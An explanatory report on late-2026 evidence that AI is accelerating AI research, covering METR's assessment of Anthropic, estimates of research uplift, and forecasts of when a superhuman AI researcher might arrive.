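Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

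Readers can't check most of this, and they have little way to test the 80% figure, which is the judgment of well-informed outsiders. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for crediting AI are among the missing parts.

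The redactions don't suggest that Anthropic was exaggerating. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

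### From twice the pace to a researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had forecast that AI would reach a comparable threshold for office work in 2050.

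They estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$ times as fast. Replacing 1.9 with 1.4, the estimate that includes other companies' models, gives only 1.32.

Under Kokotajlo's model, an acceleration of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance, and the other forecasters' models were even less aggressive. The December 2025 correction had moved the forecast dates later mostly by lowering the estimate of AI's early effect on research, but METR's finding suggested that this effect was already large.

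The acceleration also implies a much larger uplift for researchers. Cotra explains that this is because AI progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms. Suppose that out of every 100 units of progress, better algorithms normally contribute 60 and compute contributes 40. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the total to 200 requires $200 - 40 = 160$ units from algorithms, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast.

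Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour $L$ and experiment compute $C$ matter equally, so that research output is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times C}$, then labour must grow by the square of the speedup when compute is fixed. Cotra uses a speedup of two to three times for algorithms, which requires four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace requires still more labour. Cotra settles on an uplift of perhaps 10, with great uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

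That would change the August calculation dramatically. With an uplift of 10 in November instead of 2 in August, the excess has only to grow from 9 to 19. At five months per doubling, AC would arrive in about April 2027. (Cotra's figure covers all research labour, and the uplift for coding alone could be higher.)

But an uplift of 10 is hard to reconcile with the public evidence from OpenAI. Without help, its agents completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, and its researchers' answers about headcount implied an uplift closer to 1.7. Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, or labour may matter more than Cotra's formula assumes. An uplift of only two or three would initially be enough to double or triple the pace of algorithmic progress if research output depended on labour alone.

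Lifland and colleagues tried several ways to date SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

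The February 2027 date is the least reliable. The forecasters ran their existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs would have qualified, so the date comes from an unusual subset. Such a low share suggests that the model itself may be wrong, and the forecasters say they don't yet know why it failed. When they also required the runs to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

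The other methods don't depend on those rare runs, but most still use data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's benchmark scores or its staff's estimates exaggerate the acceleration, several dates in the table would be too early. The main finding also concerns well-specified tasks, while a SAR needs judgment that such tasks mostly don't require.

The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of improvement while METR's study was under way. If companies or governments acted on that call, a SAR might not arrive in 2027 even if the technical forecast was right.

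### METR's simpler model

Kwa's February model for METR has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. The smaller model's median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research and development is 2032. Kwa deliberately made cautious assumptions, including that automation never quite reaches 100%, that AI gains no separate advantage from superhuman research taste, and that people remain the bottleneck on whatever AI can't do.

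The share of research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E_{1/2}/E)^{v}}$$

Here $E$ is effective compute, the training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and $E_{1/2}$ is the level at which AI automates half of the tasks. A higher $v$ means automation spreads faster as AI improves. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires $E$ to grow by a factor of $99^{1/v}$. Kwa assumed that $1/v$ lies between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor ranges from about 1,000 to 240 million.

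At the model's starting rates, algorithms become 5 times as efficient each year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that constant pace, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. In the full model, automation speeds up research, while growth in labour and compute slows after 2029.

Part of the gap between this forecast and the AI Futures Project's comes from their different thresholds. If people are the bottleneck, 99% automation corresponds to an uplift of 100, while Kokotajlo's figure of 20 for AC corresponds to 95% automation. At the same steady pace, 95% would come one to three years before 99%. The two forecasts therefore disagreed less than the dates 2028 and 2032 suggest.

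METR's later findings also make the date forecast in February look too late. Kwa assumed that AI automated between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Cotra's estimated uplift of 10 for the autumn would correspond to 90% automation. Even in February, Kwa thought that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people slowed it down.

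### Shorter timelines and an accelerating loop

Tom Davidson, whose simple model was among those the AI Futures Project consulted, draws a narrower conclusion from METR's findings. He thinks they strongly support the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately support the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence (Davidson, 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

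For progress to keep accelerating without more computing power, better AI must provide more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort, and that effort must produce enough further improvement in AI. Davidson was most impressed by the evidence on labour, because a moderate rise in ECI scores had produced a large increase in research labour.

The evidence on total effort was less decisive. Progress had roughly doubled in speed even though growth in computing power had not accelerated, so a shortage of computing power evidently hadn't cancelled the benefit of more labour. It could still do so later. Some improvements may also work only on larger models, so researchers would need more computing power to discover them.

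Some of the recent acceleration came from methods such as reinforcement learning, which made the same effort produce more progress. If AI did not cause most of the acceleration, these methods account for more of it. Davidson therefore sees some evidence for an accelerating loop either way, but is less confident than the AI Futures Project.

Small differences in the strength of the loop can change how long progress takes by years. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes six months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months. If each takes 20% longer, they take 13 years. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, the median case was 20% longer when only research taste improved, while doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations.

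The recent pace of progress might be enough to produce a SAR in 2027 without an accelerating loop. TED-AI before 2028 probably depends much more on such a loop, because it would leave only months to go from automating AI research to matching top experts at nearly everything else. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the acceleration doesn't continue.

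### How earlier forecasts turned out

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress on AI 2027's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to 75%, then in August revised it to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its events for 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and $21 / 0.65 \approx 32$ months, which gives December 2027. At 75%, the events would begin in August 2027. This method assumes that reality follows the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed, which seems doubtful because the scenario's main claim is that progress will accelerate.

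Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own work. They averaged by category, which gave a less flattering result than averaging over individual predictions. In August they counted some clear misses, including the prediction that China would by then have merged its AI projects into one national effort. They also found that uplift, or AI-driven acceleration, was much further behind schedule than most other measures. Three months later, METR's assessment led them to put it five months ahead of the scenario. Such a quick reversal suggests that at least one of the two estimates was poor.

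On January 14, 2026, when the best measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66. The model solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. By March 5, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

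GPT-6 Astra's horizon of roughly 40 hours in September was well above the January median, though METR measured it with a different set of tasks. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. Cotra may therefore have overcorrected slightly, but the uncertainty in METR's measurements is larger than the difference.
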